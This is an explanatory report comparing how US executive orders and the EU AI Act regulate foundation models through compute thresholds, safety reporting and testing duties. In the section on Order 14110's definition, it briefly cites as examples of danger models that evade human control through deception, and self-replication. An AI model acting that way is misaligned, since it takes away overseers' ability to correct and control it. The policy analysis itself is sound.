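# How the United States and the European Union regulate foundation models through transparency and safety reporting

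## The terms and institutions behind the two approaches

The United States and the European Union both try to make large general-purpose AI models safer by getting developers to disclose how they build, test and protect them. The EU does this through a binding law, the AI Act of 2024. In the US, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report to the federal government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and in June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, under which companies can choose whether to share their models with the government. California, New York and Illinois have passed binding laws. "The US executive order" could mean either president's order, so the number is needed to tell them apart.

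### Models and their uses

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that other people can adapt to many tasks. Meta's Llama 3 is a typical family of these models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the largest version has 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also known as weights), works in several languages, writes code and uses software tools. Meta released it publicly, so a bank and a game studio can build different products on the same model.

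Each legal text uses its own term. The AI Act uses *general-purpose AI model* for a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can build into their own systems. Order 14110 used *dual-use foundation model*. Its text in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, limits the term to models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are good, or that someone could easily make good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One example is helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Order 14409 uses a still narrower term, *covered frontier model*, for a model whose hacking abilities pass a classified government benchmark.

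Product law mostly regulates uses, as does the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The case for regulating the model as well is that a weakness in it passes into every product that relies on it, while the firm selling the product usually can't inspect the training data or repeat the developer's tests. Some of the worst harms involve no product, as when a criminal asks a model to find flaws in a power company's software. The AI Act calls large-scale harm from the most capable models *systemic risk* and imposes stricter duties for models that pose it. The European Union (2024) adds in recital 110, an explanatory passage of the Act, that such risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach, and can arise at any point in its lifecycle. The lifecycle includes the months before release, when there are no uses to regulate but a thief could already copy the weights.

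### Four things a government can ask for

Discussions of AI "transparency" or "oversight" often run together four separate tools:

- Public disclosure: the developer publishes information for anyone to read. California's S.B. 53 makes large developers post their safety framework, a written policy on how they assess and limit severe risks.
- Safety reporting: the developer gives information to a government body, usually in confidence. Under Order 14110, companies had to send the federal government the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm.
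- Mandatory testing: the developer must run tests, whoever ends up reading the results. The AI Act obliges providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them.
- Approval before release: the developer must wait for the government's permission. Medicines work like this. Neither Washington nor Brussels has such a rule for foundation models.

The nearest thing to a licence that every developer has to obtain is a draft Senate bill, described by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would let the federal government stop releases, which is closer to a veto than to a licence.

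A rule that contains one of these tools can easily be mistaken for one that contains another. Until federal guidance on red-teaming arrived, for example, Order 14110 covered the results of any red-teaming a company had done, so a company that had done none had no results to report. The government can also test models even where no law requires it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a Commerce Department body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes CAISI's agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for making the results public.

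Under Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), companies may give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before they pass it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) rules out reading this scheme as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Of the terms in this section, the order is the most likely to mislead, because the access period sounds like an approval period.

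### Counting training compute

Most of the stricter duties apply only to the largest models. The AI Act and Order 14110 both identified these models by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as an addition or multiplication.

The thresholds count total FLOP, but chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second, and the two are easy to mix up. CSIS does so when it spells out "FLOPs" as operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100 chip running at 312 trillion operations per second for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. To reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a week, a developer would need about 53,000 of these chips running at full speed.

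For many language models there is a shortcut that needs no information about the chips:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. The forward pass through the network takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four.

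Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Meta's model was trained with nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, but well under half the 10^26 threshold in Executive Order 14110. It therefore meets the EU's presumption of systemic risk but would not have been subject to the US reporting duty. Meta would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the US threshold.

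For the AI Act, the European Commission accepts any estimation method that is accurate to within 30%, according to the annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Developers can use the formula, or multiply the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. With a 30% error either way, the Llama figure would range from about 2.7 to 4.9 × 10^25, still between the two thresholds.

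This form of the formula applies to dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, and the calculation includes only these active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, gives the example of Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion for each token. Training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP by this estimate, or about one twenty-ninth of the compute used for the largest Llama 3 model, which is nearly the same size.

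### Is compute a good stand-in for capability?

Regulators chose compute because models trained with more of it make smaller prediction errors, a pattern researchers call scaling laws, and smaller errors tend to go with greater abilities. Heim and Koessler add that compute is easy to calculate, that a cloud provider can check it without seeing trade secrets, and that it roughly tracks spending, which keeps small firms out of scope. They also note that a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test.

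The main objection is that compute has become a less reliable indicator of capability. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer operations, so models trained with a fixed amount of compute become more capable every year. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, could also give a small model much of a large one's capability while keeping it under the threshold. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate privately held synthetic data, including samples the developer discarded, but excludes the compute that trained the parent model in distillation.

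Developers can also use compute after training, by letting a finished model reason at length or attempt a problem many times before it answers. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined the EU threshold, the one in Order 14110 and the looser British benchmarks, and found that none of them attaches a duty to compute used at run time. In Ansari's example, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that uses more compute at run time. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but even a tenfold reduction in training compute would matter, because the US and EU thresholds differ by a factor of ten.

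Defenders of thresholds concede much of this. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) accept that the correlation has weakened but still consider compute the best proxy available before release. They would use it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models for regulators to examine more closely. Heim, who worked on both studies, had made a similar case in earlier work with Koessler. They argued that the threshold should determine which models get scrutiny and that evaluations should then inform what safeguards a developer needs.

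This is a good answer for models above the threshold, but the AI Act needs its second route for capable models below it. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk whatever its compute, and it has to amend the threshold when technology makes that necessary. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. But Heim and Koessler also put the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year, which is a reason to raise it, because a fixed threshold would cover more and more developers, including some nowhere near the frontier.

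In Order 14409, Trump dropped compute as a criterion and used a test of cyber capability instead. Cyber capability is much closer to the danger the government is worried about, but no one can test it until a working model exists.

### Orders, regulations and state statutes

The two sides also use different kinds of law, and this has mattered at least as much as where they set the thresholds.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. To impose duties on private companies, the president needs a power that Congress has already granted. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute on industrial supplies for national defence, and directed the Secretary of Commerce to require the reports. A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order with a signature. Trump cancelled Biden's, Executive Order 14110, through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January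 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Another order that month, published in the Federal Register (2025), directed senior officials to review everything that agencies had done under Order 14110. A later president could cancel Order 14409 in the same way.

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is a regulation, a type of EU law that binds companies directly in every member state without national parliaments having to pass their own versions. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, adopted it in June 2024 as Regulation 2024/1689. Changing it generally takes another law, as with the Digital Omnibus amendments of 2026, but the Act leaves some technical matters, including the compute threshold, to the Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission's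 AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models.

EU law is harder to undo, but it also took longer to become enforceable. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until a year later. Many of these duties depend on *placing on the market*, which means first making a model available in the EU. Developers that did this before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make those models comply.

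American states can pass their own laws for companies that do business there, unless federal law overrides those laws, which is called pre-emption. A president can't repeal a state statute, so Trump's Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), uses indirect means. CSIS describes a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and possible cuts in federal funding for states whose laws the administration finds onerous. Overriding the state laws outright would take an act of Congress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a House draft from June that would override them temporarily, and the Senate draft that Stan describes would also override them.

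### Timeline, October 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110. |
| 1 August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force. |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Order 14110. |
| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply. |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs S.B. 53, which takes effect on 1 January 2026. |
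| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365, aimed at state AI laws. |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409. |
| 12 June 2026 | The US government issues an export-control directive that bars non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission gains the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models with fines. |
| December 2026 | New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315 are weeks from taking effect, on 1 January 2027. |

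## Executive Order 14110: the first US reporting duty, 2023 to 2025

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) mostly instructed federal agencies to write guidance, hire specialists and study risks. Section 4.2 also directed the Secretary of Commerce to require private companies to report on their most powerful models and largest computing clusters, the first standing duty of this kind for American AI developers. Companies reported to the government confidentially, so nearly everything the public knows about the scheme comes from the order, a few official announcements and one proposed rule.

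### What made a model "dual-use"

Section 3(k) defines a dual-use foundation model by five conditions, and a model has to meet all of them:

- Its developer trained it on broad data. A model trained only on chess games would not qualify.
- It "generally uses self-supervision", which means that it learns by predicting missing parts of its training data, such as the next word, and not from labels that people have written.
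- It has at least tens of billions of parameters. The order gives no exact number.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well, or someone could easily modify it to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The last condition is the most important, and the order gives three examples of it. The first is a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is a model that enables powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets. The third is the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation, which need not involve a malicious user. The order introduces these examples with "such as", so other dangers can also meet the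 condition.

The order counted a model as dual-use even if it had technical safeguards meant to keep users away from its unsafe capabilities. This makes sense because users find ways around safeguards, and a thief who has the weights can often remove the safeguards with a little more training. The size condition, however, excluded a model with seven billion parameters no matter how dangerous it was.

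Biden also wanted the government to know about training plans before there was a model to test. Section 4.2 therefore covers *potential* dual-use foundation models and identifies them by their training compute.

### What companies had to report

Any company that was developing such a model, or "demonstrating an intent" to, had to keep the government informed about:

- its current and planned training, including the physical and cyber protections against sophisticated attackers who might tamper with it
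- who owned and who held the model's weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to improve them or to make the model safer in other ways.

Biden gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: helping non-state actors to acquire biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. This list only loosely matches the definition in section 3(k), which also includes chemical and nuclear weapons and deception.

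Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. This duty extended to companies that rented out machines and had no models of their own.

The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and computing clusters were large enough to report, and set interim thresholds until then. The threshold for models was 10^26 operations of training compute, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, in machines housed in one data centre and connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

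A cluster running at the order's threshold speed of 10^20 operations per second would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. At 40% of peak speed, a more realistic average, it would take 29 days. The order therefore covered clusters that could train a reportable model in about a month, whether or not anyone had used them to do so.

*The AI Executive Order*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, compares the 10^26-operation threshold with the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The largest version of GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10^23 operations, or about 1/318 of the threshold. The note also cites a *Time* report in which an administration official said the threshold was meant to exclude existing models and cover the next generation.

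Morrison Foerster noticed that the reports concern dual-use foundation models, but the interim thresholds apply to "any model" above them. The firm suggested that every model above a threshold must also meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model. That isn't true of some models trained on biological data. At six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens of DNA takes about 10^23 operations, which reaches the threshold. But the model has too few parameters to meet the definition, and few people would call its training data broad.

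### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

Commerce had little practical control over developers abroad, but many of them rent computing power from American companies. In subsections 4.2(c) to (e), Biden tried to reach these developers through those companies.

Biden told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign person who used their services to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Each report would include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second.

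Some foreign customers buy American cloud services through foreign resellers. Resellers would have had to report such training runs to the American provider, which would have passed the reports on to Commerce. The provider would have had to cut off any reseller that didn't report. Resellers would also have had to verify their foreign customers' identities and keep records of their names, addresses, means of payment, contact details and IP addresses.

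Biden relied on a different statute for the cloud proposal. In a letter to the Speaker of the House, printed with the order as the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he cited the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and a national emergency over cyberattacks that dated from 2015. The act gives presidents broad powers over dealings with foreigners, so the argument about the Defense Production Act did not apply to the proposal.

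The Commerce Department had a draft rule ready by the end of January 2024 but had not finalised it when Biden left office. The rule would have provided useful but narrow information. The government would have learned who was training a large model on American machines, but not necessarily what the model could do or whether anyone had tested it. The reports would have omitted developers that used their own chips or a cloud provider with no American connection.

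### From a survey to a proposed rule

The first demand on American developers was a mandatory survey. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department best known for export controls, issued it on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. BIS gave the date later in its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024).

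Three days after the survey went out, the White House said in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024), a fact sheet, that developers of the most powerful systems now had to share vital information, especially safety test results. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said in an interview quoted by Carrier Management (2024), a trade publication for insurers, that the government wanted to know systems were safe before their release and that companies had to "meet that bar". Section 4.2, however, set no safety standard for release. It let Commerce demand a company's test results but gave it no power to stop the release if they were alarming.

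For months the public learned little else. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo from the Institute for Law & AI, found that Commerce had published neither further details of the requirements nor a proposed rule. The rule came in September 2024, when BIS proposed to replace the single survey with a routine:

1. Every quarter, a company would email BIS about any training run or cluster above the thresholds that it was working on or planned to start within six months.
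2. BIS would send the company questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them.
3. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. Follow-up questions would be due within seven days.
4. A company with nothing new above the thresholds would have to confirm this each quarter, and could stop only after seven such confirmations in a row.

BIS had to ask about the order's three subjects and anything else bearing on safety, reliability or national security. It could also ask about other topics, because its questions "may not be limited to" these. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) argues that this flexibility was a large part of the rule's importance. Developers already shared some safety information voluntarily, choosing what to send and when. The rule would let BIS make those choices, and a company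 that refused could face civil or criminal penalties.

The bureau kept the main threshold for models and revised the others:

| | Order 14110 (interim) | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
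| Cluster location | A single data centre | No such condition |
| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster peak speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |

The wording on sparsity roughly doubles the number of chips a cluster needs to reach the order's threshold. Morrison Foerster had estimated that number at about 50,000 Nvidia H100s, using a speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second for each chip. Nvidia's figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation and so doubles its nominal speed. Without sparsity, a cluster would need about 101,000 H100s.

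The rule would have applied to American citizens, permanent residents and organisations, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters at the time. It estimated that the paperwork would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15.

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Under Secretary Alan Estevez presented the proposal as a continuation of the bureau's long history of surveying defence industries. This was partly a legal argument, because Commerce was relying on its survey power as the basis for the proposal.

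The comment period closed on 11 October 2024. Bullock expected BIS to adopt an amended version soon unless the next administration changed course. Trump won the election a few weeks later, and BIS had not issued a final rule when he took office.

### Did the Defense Production Act allow it?

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could get the weapons and materials it needed from private industry. Section 705 lets the president obtain, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", information that he considers necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act. It also expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

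Objections to using this power on AI developers came quickly, mainly from Republicans and libertarian groups. On the day BIS issued its survey, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation sued for government records about the decision, but did not ask the court to strike down the duty (Americans for Prosperity, *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach*, 2024). In March a witness named Chilson told a House hearing that the president had no authority to impose the order's obligations on private companies. According to the Washington Times (2024), he objected that the government would be surveying a whole industry for risks unrelated to production.

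Mehra (2025) makes the fullest case against Biden's use of the Act in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. The argument starts from section 705, which lets the president collect information only to enforce or administer the Act. The Act exists to secure supplies for national defence. Congress has widened its definition of national defence to include energy, emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure, but in Mehra's view these are still tangible matters.

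Mehra contrasts the order with earlier uses of the Act. Ford used it to speed up the Trans-Alaska pipeline, and Trump used it to get ventilators made during the pandemic. AI was not in short supply, and the order's concerns included bias, fraud and lost jobs. Mehra also thinks a court might have applied the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find powers of great economic or political significance in general statutory language.

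Bullock replies that section 705 is broad on its face and that nothing in the Act requires a survey to end. Presidents of both parties have used the Act for purposes far from weapons production, for example to supply California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis. The proposed rule is also more directly connected to defence than its critics acknowledge. BIS pointed out that manufacturers already put AI models into aircraft, tanks and signals equipment. The government therefore needed to know which companies could supply such models, how reliably the models worked, how well the companies protected them, and what an enemy might do with them.

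Parts of Mehra's argument are weak. The worries about bias and fraud come from the order's opening sections, while Section 4.2 states its own purpose, to ensure that safe and reliable AI remains available, "including for the national defense" and the protection of critical infrastructure. The economic side of the major questions argument also looks weak given the bureau's estimate of 5,000 hours. Even at $500 an hour, that is $2.5 million a year, shared among some of the richest companies in the world. Mehra adds that compliance could delay products, but the order did not require companies to wait for a response before releasing a model.

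The critics have a stronger argument about the duty's indefinite duration. LawAI, where Bullock published his analysis, considered the public arguments against the order's legality dubious, but accepted that an indefinite duty was unusual. Commerce had mostly used section 705 for one-time surveys of an industry, including one of AI in 1994. A permanent reporting system looks more like regulation, which Congress would normally have to authorise more explicitly. The text of section 705 probably still supports Biden's order, since it allows the president to require reports and mentions industry studies only as something the power "includes".

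No court decided the question. The developers were the obvious plaintiffs, but those that commented on the proposed rule did not object to mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic asked for twice-yearly instead of quarterly reports, more time to answer questions, and secure handling of its submissions. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security. Even Mehra thought a president could lawfully make AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities if the order targeted specific foreign threats.

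In February 2026, Trump's Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic provide its technology on the Pentagon's terms, as Rozenshtein (2026) describes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. Biden had used Title VII of the Act, which contains the power to gather information. Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which can force companies to accept government contracts and prioritize them. Rozenshtein points out that Republicans had called Biden's much milder reporting duty "overreach", and that Biden's use of the Act now made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act didn't apply to AI at all.

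### Did any model cross the threshold?

No publicly known model is estimated to have exceeded the order's compute threshold before Trump revoked the order. The first to exceed it in the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, a few weeks after the revocation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power used in AI, estimates training compute for notable models that developers have announced, so its data would not include a secret model.

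Grok-3 was also released some time after it was trained, so xAI must have done at least part of the work while the order was in force, and may have passed 10^26 operations before 20 January. The duty covered planned training too, so a company could have to report before passing the threshold.

In September 2024 BIS wrote that the threshold was higher than the compute of "all or virtually all models in use". Yet a month later, the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) reported that companies had already sent in red-team results, training plans and details of their clusters. Most likely, BIS chose which companies to survey based on their plans, and those companies also sent test results for smaller models they had already built. The department did not name the companies or models, or describe any results.

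Section 705 prohibits the government from publishing such confidential information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. This probably made companies more willing to be frank about weaknesses in their models and security. But it also meant that outside researchers could not check the companies' tests, and voters could not judge whether officials had used them.

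### The revocation and what survived it

Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148. That ended the president's instruction to collect the reports, less than a year after the first survey, and left the proposed rule without the order it was meant to carry out. If the official quoted in *Time* was right, Biden's staff had designed the threshold for the next generation of models, which was only just arriving when Trump revoked the order. In May 2025, Epoch AI's median projection was that around 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027.

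The voluntary parts of Biden's programme lasted longer. During the order's first year, Commerce set up the US AI Safety Institute, which signed testing agreements with two leading developers and began to examine new models before release. The Trump administration kept the institute, which is now called CAISI. NIST's guidance on managing the risks of generative AI and dual-use foundation models was already voluntary, so revoking the order did not remove any duty to follow it. The order's 10^26 threshold also reappeared in state law, including California's S.B. 53.

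The legal power also survived, because Section 705 is part of an Act of Congress and a 2012 order had already delegated its use to Commerce. A later president could bring the reports back by directing the department to send out another survey, as long as Congress kept the Act in force. When Rozenshtein wrote in February 2026, the Act's latest extension ran only until that September.

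## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

EU negotiators had just agreed on the text of the AI Act when the US Commerce Department sent out its first survey in January 2024. Chapter V of the Act (Articles 51 to 56) sets out the duties of providers of general-purpose models. All of them must document their models, and providers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents.

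### How general-purpose models came into the Act

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 as a law about the uses of AI. Smuha's *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* notes that general-purpose models were not in the first draft and were added as generative AI spread. According to European Sources Online, the Council adopted its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, and by then it wanted to impose duties on the developers of foundation models.

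In November 2023, with the negotiations nearly over, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models and jointly proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. They argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology itself. France and Germany also had young companies, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha respectively, that hoped to compete with American developers.

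The Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 9 December. It kept binding duties, put the heaviest ones only on the most capable models, and let companies use a code of practice to show that they complied.

### Which models count as general-purpose

The *EU AI Act* (2024) sets no numerical threshold in its definition of a general-purpose model, so a developer with a mid-sized model could hardly tell whether it applied. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb that a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

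GPT-3 would qualify, since its training compute was about three times the threshold of 10^23. The Commission chose this threshold as typical of a model with one billion parameters and a large amount of training data. By the shortcut formula for training compute, such a model would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach it, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3. A small model can therefore be trained on a lot of data and still fall below the threshold. The draft threshold was stricter, at 10^22, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Commission explained that its examples of models below 10^23 came from universities and research non-profits, and that it did not think they were representative of the models the Act should cover.

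The rule has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can be general-purpose. The guidelines don't bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has promised to revise the guidelines when experience or technology requires it, and the July 2025 version appears to be current.

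### What every provider has to do

Article 53 gives all providers of general-purpose models four duties:

- They must write technical documentation covering how they trained and tested the model and what their evaluations found, keep it up to date, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
- They must give information about the model's capabilities and limitations to firms that want to build it into their own AI systems.
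- They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- They must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training, following the AI Office's template.

The training summary is the only one of these documents that the Act requires a provider to publish. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the technical documentation includes the model's architecture, training compute and energy consumption. The AI Office sees this documentation only on request and must keep it confidential.

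The Act requires a model's provider to offer documentation to firms that build on the model, even if they don't ask for it. The documentation must cover the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, how to integrate it, and where its training data came from. The firms still depend on the provider's own description, and the Act lets the provider protect its trade secrets.

The Act exempts providers of open-source models from both kinds of documentation on the grounds that anyone can already examine an open model. But open weights reveal little about training data, so the copyright policy and the public summary remain compulsory.

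To qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The European Commission interprets these conditions strictly. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research use or requires companies with more than a certain number of users to get separate permission. The provider cannot charge for the model, or offer it only on its own website alongside advertisements. It can sell optional support, and its licence can prohibit uses that would seriously endanger public safety.

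The exemption for open-source models does not apply to models with systemic risk. Anyone can download the largest Llama 3 model, but its training compute is above the EU threshold, so Meta must provide the same documentation as the provider of a closed model unless it rebuts the presumption of systemic risk.

### The presumption of systemic risk

Under the Act, systemic risk comes from "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Training compute is only evidence of them. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them, but the provider can try to prove otherwise.

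A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute crossing the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, or of learning that it will. Providers reserve computing power long in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate a model's total compute before the main training run begins. An estimate above the threshold starts the two-week period. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking compute, because its later fine-tuning of the model adds to the total.

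The Commission therefore gets an early warning much like the one Biden wanted from Order 14110, but the order covered training itself, while the EU rule does not cover all training. Article 2 excludes research and development before a model is placed on the market, and a provider is by definition someone who places a model on the market. A company that trained a huge model purely for research, with no plan to offer it in Europe, would have nothing to notify.

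The Commission has narrowed this gap by also treating a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service it provides to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. It is unclear whether this includes a developer that uses an unreleased model to write the code for its next one.

### Rebutting the presumption

When a provider submits its notification, it can argue that the model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. The European Commission looks for benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, and considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. The argument is more likely to succeed for a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP than for one at 10^26 FLOP.

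Safeguards do not help a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk. In the Commission's view, a dangerous model with good safeguards still poses that risk, and the provider must keep managing it. US Executive Order 14110 took the same approach to dual-use models.

Sending arguments does not suspend the stricter duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties have applied since the model met the threshold. If it accepts the arguments, the duties end when the provider is told of the decision, and the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

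The test gets harder to meet every year because it compares a model with the most advanced ones. Meta released the largest Llama 3 model in 2024, so it has until August 2027 to bring the model into compliance. By then, Meta could plausibly argue that a three-year-old model is far behind the most advanced ones.

### Designating smaller models, and the argument over 10^25

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, and a recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* summarises them: the size or quality of the training data, the number of business and individual users, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. The Commission says in its answers to questions about AI agents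 that autonomy and tool use can be decisive.

Some of these criteria have little to do with how a developer trained the model. A modest model with a hundred million users could qualify because any fault in it would affect so many people. After six months, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider but must give detailed new reasons. The Commission must also publish and update a list of all models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

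The 10^25 threshold has drawn criticism since before the duties applied. France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. By April 2026, tens of models were about to pass the threshold, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), and the Commission still had not committed to changing it.

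According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. This order is unfortunate. Raising the threshold without better criteria would free some harmless models from the stricter duties, but the Commission would then have to find and designate a larger number of capable models one by one. The threshold was unchanged in the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's page for Article 51.

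### The four added duties

*Article 55* requires providers of models with systemic risk to do four more things:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures
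- protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

These duties go further than Order 14110, which did not require companies to reduce a risk they had found. But they do not require a provider to publish anything, so the public learns about evaluations and incidents only if the provider chooses to publish them or another rule requires it.

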